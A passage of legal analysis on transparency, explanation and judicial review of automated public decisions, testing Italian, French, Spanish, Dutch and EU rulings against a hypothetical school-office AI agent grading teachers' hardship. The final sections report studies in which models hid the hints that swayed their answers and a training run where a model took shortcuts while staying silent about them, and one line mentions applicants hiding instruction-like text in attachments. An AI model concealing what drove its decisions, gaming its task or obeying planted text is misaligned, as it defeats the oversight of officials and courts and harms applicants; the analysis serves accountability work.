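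Paragraph 16 also fits poorly with paragraph 15.1, where the judges invoked the EU right to good administration. Under that right, an authority must hear people before it decides against them, and people can hardly use it if they do not know that a procedure is under way. The remarks on notice were unnecessary to the outcome because, as the Council of State had observed, the tribunal had not annulled the transfers for lack of notice.

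### The school-office agent under each theory

The school-office agent would fail TAR Lazio's test because no human official conducts the inquiry, even though the agent looks at individual circumstances and gives reasons. The variant, in which an official only confirms a finished list, would probably fail too.

The Council of State's two theories give a more mixed result, especially if the agent leaves the ranking to a conventional sorting program.

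| What the court requires | Sorting the posts | Grading hardship |
|---|---|---|
| People make the rule and the machine only applies it (2270) | Met | Not met, as officials wrote only general instructions |
| The rule settles every possible case in advance (2270) | Met | Not met |
| The software has no discretion (2270) | Met | Not met |
| The software serves a power that the law gives the authority (8472) | Met | Met |
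| The authority can check whether the result is logical and lawful (8472) | Met, by rerunning the program | Doubtful, as the agent's justification may not reflect how it chose the grade |

The agent therefore appears unlawful under judgment 2270. The office might reply that, at least in the variant, the agent only prepares a decision. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) quotes judgment 4857/2025, where the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that only supports decisions "strictly" left to people.

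An official's signature does not settle which of these the agent's work is. Carloni also calls a decision algorithmic when the software's contribution is decisive and the official cannot review the reasoning behind it. This test is better because an office could otherwise avoid the limits on automated discretion by having someone approve hundreds of grades without reading the letters.

The office could instead redesign the system to satisfy judgment 2270 by publishing a table that gives fixed points for defined situations, such as being the only carer of a parent with a certified severe disability. Officials would exercise their discretion when writing the table, and the agent would only match documents to it. The office could also give everyone 30 days to send missing certificates, which would have been enough for Dario.

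No table covers every hardship, but the rule could send any unlisted case to an official. The software would then have a defined instruction for every case, including improbable ones, without having to judge the unlisted ones. The agent would still have to interpret documents, and the judges favoured automation where the data are certain. The office would therefore do best to rely on certificates and registers, and to pass doubtful papers to an official too.

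Under judgment 8472, the original agent might be lawful if it met certain conditions. One obstacle is that the judgment separately requires a human contribution, and in the basic version nobody can intervene before the notices go out. The court's emphasis on technical discretion also supports automating only part of the agent's work, such as assessing how far an illness disables someone, which is largely a medical question. Deciding whether caring for a sick father should count for more than living near young children is a choice between interests, and only the judgment's general statement supports automating it.

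The office also should not read paragraph 16 as permission to leave the whole inquiry to the agent. Article 6 of Law 241/1990 gives the official in charge the job of asking for further statements and documents, which is what the agent did when it emailed Dario. If the agent takes over that job, Dario needs at least a named person he can ask for more time.

### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

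Almost ten months before judgment 2270, France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018) had considered software that changes its own rules. A data protection bill allowed authorities to make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Its challengers argued that authorities would stop assessing individual situations. They also objected that self-learning algorithms could revise the rules they applied, so that the authorities would no longer know what those rules were.

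In decision 2018-765 DC, of 12 June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision. It reasoned that the bill only let algorithms apply rules and criteria that the body responsible had set in advance, and it noted three conditions:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works, it cannot rely on the algorithm alone.
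- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to decide without relying solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, which include data about health.

The Council also held that the responsible body must keep control of the processing and of how it develops, so that it can explain to the person affected, clearly and in detail, how it applied the processing to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision unless that body controls and validates it.

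French law thus lets an authority wait until an appeal to involve a person, which is later than judgment 8472 allows. It is closer to judgment 2270 in that people are expected to set the rules beforehand. The French decision does not bind Italian courts, but they could use its approach to allow machine-learning models without letting the rules change unnoticed.

The school-office agent might not breach the ban on self-revision if its model's parameters stay fixed. The office would still struggle to meet the duty to explain, because it cannot show in detail why the model graded Carla's hardship as serious and Dario's as moderate. If the supplier replaced the model, the office would also have to keep control of that change. However, French law would rule out the basic version before these questions arose. That version decides between Carla and Dario using their fathers' medical information,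 and an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that processes health data.

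## Knowability and access to the rule the software follows

Italian law, like French law, requires an authority to explain its software, but the Italian duty grew out of the right to see administrative documents. Gilda relied on that right in 2016 when it asked for the algorithm behind the teacher transfers.

### The tribunal's ruling on the source code

The ministry gave the union a memorandum that began with five pages on the legal rules. It then described the program in three stages (preparing the input data, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results) and gave sample cases. In judgment 3769/2017, TAR Lazio (2017) accepted that an ordinary citizen could understand from the memorandum how the software worked, but still ordered the ministry to hand over a copy of the source code within 30 days.

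The ministry had argued that source code is not an administrative document. Article 22 of Law 241/1990 defines such documents broadly, as representations in any medium of acts that a public body holds and that concern activity of public interest. The ministry read this definition as only listing the forms that an administrative act can take. It argued that the requested item still had to be administrative by nature, and that a computer program was not.

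The tribunal replied that the program had become the procedure, because it alone determined which place a teacher got, and both the gathering of facts and the final decision happened inside it. The tribunal therefore classed the program as a computerised administrative act, a label that the Council of State later used in judgment 2270 and dropped in judgment 8472.

The tribunal also answered several objections to this classification. Officials and teachers usually cannot read programming languages, but the ministry had chosen the tool, and a teacher can hire an expert who can read the code. A private company had written the program, but Article 22 covers privately produced material that an authority uses in its public work. The tribunal disagreed that software merely carries out a decision officials have already made. It thought that the ministry had settled only the outlines of the decision,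 and that the program determined its content in each case.

The tribunal was willing to treat the program as an intellectual work protected by copyright, but Article 24 of the statute does not list such works among the exceptions to access. Copyright protects the owner's economic interests, and a union that copies code to defend its members does not exploit it commercially. Gilda could use the code only for that purpose and would answer to the owner for any misuse.

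The ministry had also cited a 2016 decree that lets authorities refuse requests to protect intellectual property and trade secrets. TAR Lazio held that this exception belongs to generalised civic access, a separate right meant to let the public monitor the administration. Someone who asks under Law 241/1990 must show a direct, concrete and current interest in the document, but can see more than someone using civic access. The ministry might therefore have had a stronger case for refusing a journalist who requested the same code.

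HPE Services, the contractor, led a consortium with Finmeccanica that had won the contract to run the ministry's education applications. It wrote both the program and the memorandum. The tribunal found the memorandum insufficient because it came from an interested party and because only the code could reveal programming errors. The second reason is stronger, because a description is based on what its author believes the program does and so leaves out any errors the author hasn't noticed.

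The ruling is weaker authority on trade secrecy than it looks, because nobody argued before the tribunal that releasing the code would damage a supplier's business. The ministry never stated who held the economic rights in the program, so the tribunal presumed that the contract gave them to the ministry, or at least that HPE Services had none. The company had not mentioned any rights in its memorandum and took no part in the case.

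### The list of knowable elements

Two years later the Council of State turned access to one program into a general requirement. In paragraph 8.3 of judgment 2270 it held that the algorithm must be "knowable", under a strengthened version of the transparency principle, in all of these respects:

- who its authors are
- the process they used to develop it
- how it reaches a decision
- the priorities it applies when it evaluates and decides
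- the data that the authority selected as relevant

For the placement program, this would include the role of HPE Services, how its programmers turned the collective agreement into code, the steps that matched teachers with posts, and which facts about each teacher counted. The disputed order of preference and score is a clear example of a priority.

The court also required the rule to be comprehensible, so that people could check that the results followed the law and the authority's own aims, and so that judges could review the rule. The technical formula must come with explanations that translate it into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and the judge can read. Gilda first received a readable description without the code, and later received code that its engineers could not understand because files and documentation were missing.

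Although the list does not mention source code, an authority would find it hard to argue that a thorough explanation is enough for a conventional program. The court asked for full knowledge of a rule "expressed in a language different from legal language", and in such a program that rule exists in the code.

In paragraph 13.1 of judgment 8472, the Council of State repeated the list and added that the authority itself needs this transparency, not only the people affected by the decision. An office that does not know how its own software works therefore has a problem even if no one complains. The court also drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under Articles 13 and 14, people must be told that an automated decision process exists and, at least where it is fully automated, be given meaningful information about its logic. Article 15 lets them request this information themselves,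 even after the decision.

In the same paragraph, the court rejected trade secrecy as an objection to transparency. It reasoned that companies that put their software at the service of public power evidently accept the transparency that comes with it. This goes well beyond judgment 3769/2017, which had presumed that the contractor had no economic rights to lose. But the court addressed the matter in one sentence and did not weigh a supplier's losses against a teacher's need to know.

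### Subsidy records in a central system

In judgment 4929/2025, which concerned farm subsidies in Sardinia, the Council of State (2025) rejected the defence, which authorities sometimes raise, that they cannot disclose information because they do not control the system that holds it.

Two co-owners of farmland wanted to sue a man who claimed to be the tenant. To calculate their loss, they asked ARGEA, the regional agency that pays farm subsidies, what he had applied for and received since 2015. ARGEA replied that algorithms handled the payments automatically in a central system. It said it could extract the figures only by paying the consortium of companies that ran the national farm database.

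The court dismissed ARGEA's appeal. The agency was responsible for managing and paying the subsidies, so it had to obtain the data, however difficult that was in practice. Not having the records would have been a valid defence only if responsibility for them had passed to another body after they were created. The landowners would pay for reproducing the data. The judges added that an authority with primary responsibility cannot use the unknowability of its computer systems as an excuse.

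Since the landowners wanted payment records, not the formula behind them, the court could have settled the case under ordinary rules on access to documents. Its remarks on algorithms therefore offer little guidance on how much of a program an authority must reveal. The practical holding matters more for AI agents, whose records are often stored on a supplier's servers.

### The BOSCO ruling in Spain

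BOSCO is a Spanish government program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code in September 2018. It reported that the program had wrongly refused widows and had demanded a form of consent from large families that the rules did not require.

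The ministry eventually gave Civio a functional specification and a set of test cases, but refused to release the code. Two lower courts upheld the refusal. On 11 September 2025, Spain's supreme court reversed them and ordered the state to provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, 2025, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

Unlike TAR Lazio, the court held that the program was a tool, not an administrative act or a regulation, and that copyright protected its code. Under Spain's transparency law, however, an authority can refuse access on intellectual property grounds only where the refusal is proportionate. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The judges thought this purpose much weaker here because the state had made the program itself, for a public task and largely outside any market. The state could reduce the remaining risk by forbidding further distribution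 or imposing a duty of confidentiality.

The security objection was more substantial. A government IT official and the national cryptology centre had warned that disclosure makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious. According to the official, attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws and reach records on income, disability or gender violence. The Tribunal Supremo accepted the finding of a risk because it had no power to reopen it. But it reasoned that the same risk arises whenever anyone discloses code, so treating it as decisive would make the right of access meaningless. The code contained no personal data. The judges also observed that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid tracing app.

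The Spanish judges concluded that a functional explanation was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check in detail whether the program's instructions matched the legal conditions for the discount. TAR Lazio had made the same point about errors, but the Spanish judges limited it more carefully. They stressed that BOSCO affected people at risk of energy poverty, gave no reasons when it refused someone, and had no independent supervisor. Their general holding is that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so another authority could try to show that its program is different.

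The Italian and Spanish rulings are each strong where the other is weak. The Italian ministry had not raised security, and TAR Lazio refused to consider grounds missing from the original refusal. The Spanish court let the state add new grounds during the litigation and answered them. But its reasoning on copyright depends heavily on state ownership and would carry less weight against a private supplier, whereas the Italian holding in judgment 8472 covers suppliers directly.

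In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio says that the complete code will let it look for further errors. It does not expect other authorities to disclose their code willingly. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), the foundation is preparing new requests that rely on the judgment and will choose two or three refusals to challenge in court.

### What the school office could disclose

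The school office from the earlier example has several kinds of material, some of which belong to the supplier, but no single file that corresponds to the placement program's source code. Dario and a judge would learn something different from each kind of material.

| Material | What Dario would learn | What a judge would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Which product graded his request | Whether the office used the same version for everyone |
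| Instructions to the agent | The criteria that the office chose | Whether those criteria are lawful |
| Tool permissions | Which registers the agent could search, and that it could email him without approval | What the agent could do before an official had to step in |
| Retrieved documents | Which papers about him the agent used | Whether it lacked, ignored or misread something |
| Evaluation results | How often it made mistakes in tests | Whether the office had good grounds to rely on it |
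| Action logs | What it did in his case, and when | Which step led to the disputed result |
| Weights | Nothing that he could read | Nothing directly, though an expert could use them to rerun the case |

Dario lost the post because he could not get a certificate within ten days, so seeing both the log and the instructions would help him most. The log would show the email, the deadline and the date on which the agent graded his hardship. The instructions would show whether the office had set the ten-day deadline. If it had, he could challenge that rule as unreasonable. If the instructions contained no deadline, the model had set it, and no official had considered whether it was fair.

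The retrieved documents raise a privacy problem. Dario would like to compare his letter with Carla's, which describes her father's illness. In the Sardinian case, the first-instance tribunal gave the supposed tenant no veto over disclosure, partly because the law protects financial data less strongly than certain other categories, which include health data. The office might have to remove details that identify Carla's father, or leave a court to compare the two files.

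Evaluation results would be most useful if they covered the fault that Dario suspects. The office could word the same facts in twenty ways and count how often the grade changed. A teacher with a badly written letter would learn more from that number than from a general accuracy score. But the office or its supplier would design the test, and a favourable result would not prove that the agent had treated Dario correctly. The Spanish ministry's test cases had the same weakness.

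The list in judgment 2270 also includes the authors and the development process. The office can say who wrote the instructions and how its staff tested them, but only the supplier can say in detail what text it used to train the model and how it later adjusted the model's behaviour. A product name and a link to a marketing page alone would not meet the requirement.

### Whether the instructions count as the rule

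The model's weights, its numerical parameters, are the nearest equivalent to the placement program's code, but disclosing them would not serve the same purpose. TAR Lazio could tell teachers to hire an expert because an expert can follow a conventional program from one instruction to the next. No expert can read through billions of weights and find the rule by which the model classifies one sick father as a "serious" case and another as a "moderate" one.

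An expert could still use the weights for experiments, for instance by adding the diagnosis to Dario's letter and seeing whether the grade rises. But such tests would only require running the same version of the model with the same settings and documents, which the supplier could allow through its ordinary service without giving the weights away. A right to such tests would help Dario more than a copy of the weights, and the supplier would give up much less.

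The office might reply that the rule is readable because it consists of the agent's instructions and tool permissions. People wrote both, and a teacher can understand a page of plain Italian more easily than COBOL. The office might add that criteria and reasons could be enough for an agent, because teachers get both when officials grade hardship, and nobody has ever asked to examine an official's thoughts.

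Ordinary software enforces an AI agent's permissions, so an agent with no tool for changing the staffing database cannot change it. An expert can check the permission settings like any other code. Permissions can therefore be a real rule about what the agent may do, although they do not determine which teacher it favours.

Instructions are different, because the result also depends on how the model interprets a phrase such as "serious family hardship". If they were published, Dario would know what the office meant to happen, much as Gilda did when it had only the memorandum. Instructions are still better than the memorandum, because they are the text the model receives and not a later account of it.

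The comparison with officials also does not fully support the office's position. The Council of State asked for a strengthened form of transparency because software expresses its rule in an unfamiliar language. An agent's written justification would not make that general rule knowable. Whether it can count as reasons for a particular decision is a separate question.

Sorting the posts would therefore pass if the office used a conventional program and released its code. Grading hardship would not pass, because the instructions reveal only part of how the agent decides. The published table of fixed points would solve most of this problem if the log recorded which entry the agent chose for each teacher.

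Disclosing the agent's instructions creates a risk that did not exist with the placement program. Applicants could copy the phrases that produce a high grade, or hide text in an attachment that the agent would mistake for an instruction. The Tribunal Supremo's reasoning suggests that the office would have to show a specific danger and weigh it, not just mention security. Such a danger might justify withholding the technical filters against hidden text, or showing them only to an expert under a duty of confidentiality. It would not justify hiding the criteria, because teachers need them to send the right documents.

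### A model that an outside company owns

HPE Services built its program for the ministry, but the developer of a general-purpose model sells the same product to thousands of customers. It may never hear of the school office, especially if the office bought its agent from a reseller. The developer could argue that it never put its model at the service of public power, so it never accepted the transparency that judgment 8472 attaches to that choice. This argument carries some weight on whether the developer consented, but the office cannot rely on it.

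Dario's claim is against the office, which cannot refuse him by citing its supplier's secrets. It also cannot refuse on the grounds that the logs are on another company's servers, since ARGEA made a similar argument and lost. But neither judgment lets the office force the supplier to hand anything over. The office has to secure the information in the contract, and if no supplier will agree, it should not use the model for work that requires such disclosure.

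Owning the software would solve only part of the problem. Benelli explains that, under the Digital Administration Code, a public body should where possible acquire ownership of programs that a company develops for it, so that other public bodies can reuse them. Benelli thinks transparency is another reason to do so. The public body could own the instructions and the software that connects the model to the registers, but it could hardly acquire a model that already existed. The office could instead run its own copy of a model whose developer has published the weights. It would then control the logs and which version it used, but the weights would be no easier to read.

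Control of the version matters because suppliers update their models. If the supplier installed a new version between Carla's request and Dario's, different versions would have graded their competing claims, perhaps under the same product name. Gilda could ask for the code months after the 2016 transfers because the ministry still had it. A school office would need to record the exact version beside each grade and make sure experts could still run it for as long as teachers can sue.

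The Naples tribunal has ruled on a change of algorithm during a procedure. Its judgment 7003/2022, which Mattoscio (2023) attributes to the Council of State, annulled notices from AGEA, another farm payments agency. AGEA had used a new algorithm to recalculate the reductions and penalties on applications for payments to mountain areas in Campania. The judges held that a new algorithm cannot reduce people's procedural protection, and that the recipients must be able to understand the algorithm. By the same reasoning, if the school office regraded Dario's request with an updated model, it would have to tell him about the change and explain what difference it made.

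## Reasons, proof and full judicial review

People may be unable to understand a decision even when the authority has disclosed every file. In judgment 2270, the Council of State therefore also required comprehensibility, meaning that the authority must state its technical formula in words as a legal rule.

### From technical formula to legal rule

Suppose, as an invented example, that a program sorts the requests for one area by preference and score. If it sorts by preference first, a teacher with 60 points who made the area her first choice comes ahead of a teacher with 80 points who made it her second. If it sorts by score first, the order is reversed. Both versions run without error, and a programmer can swap them with a few keystrokes, but in law they are two different rules, and the 2016 collective agreement had wording that supported each. If the ministry had put its formula into words,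 it would have had to say which rule it had chosen and why.

The court accepted that building an algorithm takes technical, statistical and administrative skills as well as legal ones, but held that the authority must still explain the result. In judgment 8472, it also based the comprehensibility requirement on EU law. It said that comprehensibility completes knowability, and defined it by the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the General Data Protection Regulation.

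These two foundations call for different explanations, since Judgment 2270 is about the general rule and the regulation gives each person a right to information about a decision that affects them. A ministry could provide one without the other. The music teacher from Pesaro could not learn why she got Trapani from a public notice that score comes before preference. If the ministry instead wrote to her that a colleague with more points took the nearest post, a judge could not tell from that letter whether it was right to put points first.

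Botto (2024), in *Decisone algoritmica, discrezionalità e sindacato del giudice amministrativo*, points out that an authority cannot explain a system's logic unless it understands that logic. Botto thinks many advanced AI systems cannot meet the requirement today, because only rule-based programs are reasonably transparent. Santangeli (2024), in *Riflessioni sul controllo giudiziale del potere*, reports a stricter view among legal scholars that the authority may not subject people to the process if a meaningful explanation is impossible in practice. On that view, the school-office agent could not grade hardship unless an explanation can be meaningful without fully accounting for the model.

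### Dutch and EU rulings on what an explanation must contain

The Dutch Council of State dealt with a similar problem on 17 May 2017, almost two years before judgment 2270. Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature areas, and relied on the results when granting permits. An environmental foundation challenged permits for farms in the province of Noord-Brabant.

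The Dutch judges warned that a partly automated system of this kind can become a black box for the people it affects. People who cannot check the choices, data and assumptions behind a result go to court in a weaker position than the authority. The judges therefore required the responsible ministers to publish all three in full, in good time and without being asked, in a form outsiders could use.

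"Assumptions" is a useful addition to the Italian list. A program like AERIUS has to assume how much ammonia each type of cattle shed emits, and an opponent with a good expert can challenge that figure even if the arithmetic is correct. When the school office's agent gave Dario ten days, the office also assumed that a hospital can issue a specialist's certificate in that time.

On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice interpreted the words that the Italian judges had borrowed from the data protection regulation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too weak. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, how it had used her data.

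The EU court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

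In judgment 8472, the Italian judges simply rejected trade secrecy as an objection. The EU court was more cautious and told companies to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The Dutch ruling mainly helps people who have the time and expert help to challenge a decision, while the EU ruling helps people who have neither. Dario needs both kinds of explanation. A complete log of the agent's run would let his expert look for mistakes, but someone would still need to tell him in a few sentences why he lost the post. The EU court's suggestion is promising because the office could produce this short explanation by rerunning the grading with one fact changed, without understanding the model's weights.

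But the explanation must describe what the office "actually applied". If the model produced a fluent paragraph about hardship alongside the grade, but the grade depended on something else, that paragraph would not satisfy the EU court.

### What full review covers

Under paragraph 8.4 of judgment 2270, the administrative court must be able to examine every component of the automated process and whether the rule is logical and reasonable. The judges listed four components: how the authority built the process, how it entered the data, whether the data were valid and how it managed the data. The list also fits AI agents well, though each item involves different work for an agent.

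| What the judge examines | Placement program | School-office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Whether the code followed the statute and the collective agreement | The instructions, the tools and the choice of model |
| Data entry | Whether the teacher's score and preferences went in correctly | Whether the agent read the letter and attachments correctly |
| Validity of the data | Whether the score was right in the first place | Whether the register was up to date and the certificate genuine |
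| Handling of the data | Whether records went missing or got mixed up | What the agent kept, shortened or left out between steps |
| Reasonableness of the rule | Whether the order of score and preference was lawful | Whether the hardship criteria and the ten-day deadline were fair |

Santangeli quotes the legal scholar Neri, who reads this review as having two stages. The court first examines the automation itself, including the collection and checking of data, and then asks whether the resulting decision is lawful. This order also makes sense for an AI agent, because a judge who starts with a well-written justification may never notice that the agent misread a date.

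Full judicial review has worried some lawyers. In paragraph 8.2 the Council of State accepted that a judge may have to make assessments "for the first time on a 'human' level" that a machine had made alone. Botto recalls that in 2018 Filippo Patroni Griffi, then president of the Council of State, expressed doubts about this shift. If no official has weighed the interests at stake, the judge may end up doing so, although Italian law leaves that weighing to the administration and lets courts correct only serious defects in it.

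The risk was small for the placement program because the law determined who should get which post. It is greater when an agent grades hardship. Judgment 2270 offers some protection because it describes the review as similar in scope to that of decisions officials make by traditional means. "Full" therefore seems to mean that the judge may examine every part of the process, not that the judge may replace the authority's choice. If Dario won, the court could annul the grade and send his request back to the office, but it should not grade his father's illness itself.

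A judge's review also depends on the authority having checked its own tool. In judgment 4297/2023, which Santangeli quotes, the Council of State held that an authority must verify that a tool it uses to gather facts works correctly and fits the rules governing the power it is exercising, even if the tool counts as artificial intelligence. An authority with no record of this check would be at a disadvantage in any lawsuit.

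### Why opacity alone was enough

Claimants in Italian administrative courts normally have to supply the evidence available to them. The teachers in judgment 8472 had their scores, their preferences and the posts they received, but not the workings of the program. In paragraph 16 the Council of State moved from that gap to annulment in five steps:

1. The teachers' place in the ranking gave them a legitimate expectation, and the result had disappointed it.
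2. The authority owed them an account of why, because transparency in automated decisions is tied to the duty to give reasons.
3. The ministry had only assumed that the software's operations were lawful, which an authority must always prove.
4. To prove it, the ministry had to explain at least what instructions it gave and how the software worked. It had not done so.
5. Nobody could therefore understand how the program had assigned the vacancies, and the court held that this was a defect serious enough in itself to invalidate the procedure.

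The court thus treated opacity as a breach of the ministry's duty, not as evidence that the software had made mistakes. This is sound because an authority would otherwise benefit from keeping poor records, which would make it harder for anyone to prove a case against it.

The judges did look for factual support, noting that the ministry had carried out the tribunal's judgment in a way that satisfied the claimants. They took this as indirect confirmation, but it adds very little because the Council of State had refused to suspend the judgment in May 2019 and the ministry had to obey it.

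The program may have placed most people correctly, which is an argument against annulling its decisions just because they were opaque. Under Article 21-octies of Law 241/1990, a court does not annul a bound decision for a procedural fault if its content clearly could not have been different. But the ministry could hardly have used this defence without showing what a correct run would have produced, and that would have required the explanation it had failed to give. A school office would also struggle to use it for a hardship grade, because grading is discretionary and another result is nearly always possible.

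A school office might try to exploit a qualification in paragraph 16. The authority must explain how the software worked only "if and insofar as" people can reconstruct this, because the operations depend on human action before, during or after the run. The office could argue that it has explained its instructions and that no human action determined what happened inside the model.

That reading would give authorities the lightest burden of proof for the least explainable systems, and it conflicts with the statement in the same passage that lawfulness must always be proved. The qualification more plausibly concerns which facts an authority can describe in its explanation. It does not mean that a decision should be upheld when the available facts explain too little.

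### Rerunning an agent's case

An expert can test a fixed program by running the original version on the original data and comparing the output with the published placements. Any difference would point to missing files, altered data or human intervention. With an agent, the result may differ even if nobody has hidden or changed anything.

| Source of variation | Effect on a rerun | What the office must keep |
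|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | The agent may ask for another document or choose another grade | The settings and every original output |
| Rounding on the supplier's servers | The wording may change even with randomness switched off | Details of the software and hardware, where available |
| A new version of the model | A different model handles the case | The exact version, with a right to run it later |
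| Updated registers | The agent sees this year's facts | A dated copy of every search result |
| Other people's replies | Nobody will answer the same email in the same way twice | The full correspondence |

Rounding differences can change a model's answer even when the request stays the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same short request 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects how the computer rounds its sums. When the researchers rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. An office could ask its supplier for this kind of setup.

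A complete match also becomes less likely as a case gets longer. If the model repeats its original output 95% of the time at each step, and the steps vary independently, a run of six steps will match completely about 74% of the time, and a run of 40 steps only about 13% of the time.

An expert can avoid much of this by replaying one step at a time. She gives the same version of the model exactly the text it received before it graded Dario's hardship, and repeats the step 100 times. If the grade comes out "moderate" 55 times and "serious" 45 times, it was close to random, and a judge could find it unreasonable however well the justification reads. If it comes out "moderate" 99 times, he did not lose the post by chance, and the judge can concentrate on the criteria and the deadline.

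The log in the school-office example would not allow this test. It shows the agent's messages and register queries, but the expert needs the complete text that the model received at each step, including the instructions and attachments. The office would have to store that text securely, since it contains medical information about other people's relatives. It has a strong incentive to keep the text, because under judgment 8472 it must prove that the process was lawful, and it would need the text to do so.

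### Whether an agent's reasons reflect what drove its action

A replay can show how stable a grade is, but not why the model gave it. The obvious place to look for the reason is the chain of thought, a separate passage in which many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor would choose it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet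 acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint in 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the hint types, it was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that invited the models to stay consistent with an earlier answer. A colleague's provisional grade in the file could influence an agent in the same way.

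The justification that Dario receives is closer to a model's final answer than to its private reasoning. In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
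| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, yet in 92.5% of its cases in the companion study, the hint appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer. An office that keeps only the justification beside each grade may therefore lose the most informative part of the record. Keeping the reasoning as well would help a great deal if the supplier provides it in full rather than as a summary, but some influences would still be missing from the record.

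The exact percentages may be inaccurate. The companion study searched for keywords such as "professor" or "source", so it could miss a paraphrase or count an unrelated use of a word. Some of the wrong answers may also have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted clues are also very different from letters about sick parents. The experiments are good evidence that a model's stated reasons can omit a decisive factor, but they don't show how often the school office's agent omits one.

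Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

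In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence about them. However, this was one small run and not part of any model that Google released.

A public body could create similar pressure without meaning to. If the school office asked its supplier to train the agent on which justifications survive appeals, the agent might learn to grade better, or it might learn to leave out whatever teachers' lawyers tend to attack. The office would see fewer successful appeals either way.

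*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined language-model agents in a social simulation and found that they generally carried out the decisions they stated, but failed earlier, in drawing the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured gap differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers guessed the decision from the free text with a simple search or had the agent mark it explicitly. The office should therefore make its agent record each grade in a fixed field, so that nobody has to infer it from a paragraph. It should also check that the grade follows from the facts the agent has listed.

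Written reasoning may become less informative as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth to work partly outside the usual sequence of steps. This account is second-hand, but an office planning to rely on reasoning logs should ask its supplier whether its model uses such a technique before signing a contract.

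### The comparison with human officials

A defender of the agent could reply that officials also explain their decisions after the fact, and often wrongly. In a study reported in 1977, for example, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Courts still accept reasons from people with the same limitations, because a judge asks whether the stated reasons support the decision, not what went on in the official's head.

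This reply works well when the judge can verify the reason independently. If the office published a table of points and the agent wrote that Dario gets 10 points because he is his father's only carer, the judge can check the table and the population register. The model's inner workings then hardly matter, just as an official's mood wouldn't matter if she had added up the points correctly.

Reviewing the agent's reasons is a much weaker check when the grade is open-ended. The agent could write a plausible paragraph for calling Dario's hardship moderate and an equally plausible one for calling it serious. A judge who asks only whether the reasons support the grade would have to accept either, even though the grade decides who goes to Lecce.

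Italian law also requires more than a plausible justification. Under Article 3 of Law 241/1990, the authority must state the facts and legal reasons that "determined" its decision. Judges look for outward signs that the stated reason was not the real one, such as a contradiction, an ignored document or different treatment of two similar cases. They could start by comparing Carla's and Dario's cases, since their fathers have the same illness.

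Officials and models also differ in practical ways. A court or a superior can question an official about her reasons, and she may face consequences if she lied. Different officials also have different blind spots, whereas a model that favours well-written letters will do so in every request it handles. Santangeli treats the need for human reasons as one of the main unsolved problems of automated procedure, because the law expects an official to give reasons for a decision that the software largely made.

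In one respect, though, the agent is easier to test than a person: unlike an official, it can be rerun on the same case with one fact changed and no memory of the first run. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, describes a method that a court expert could adapt. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as that explanation implies.

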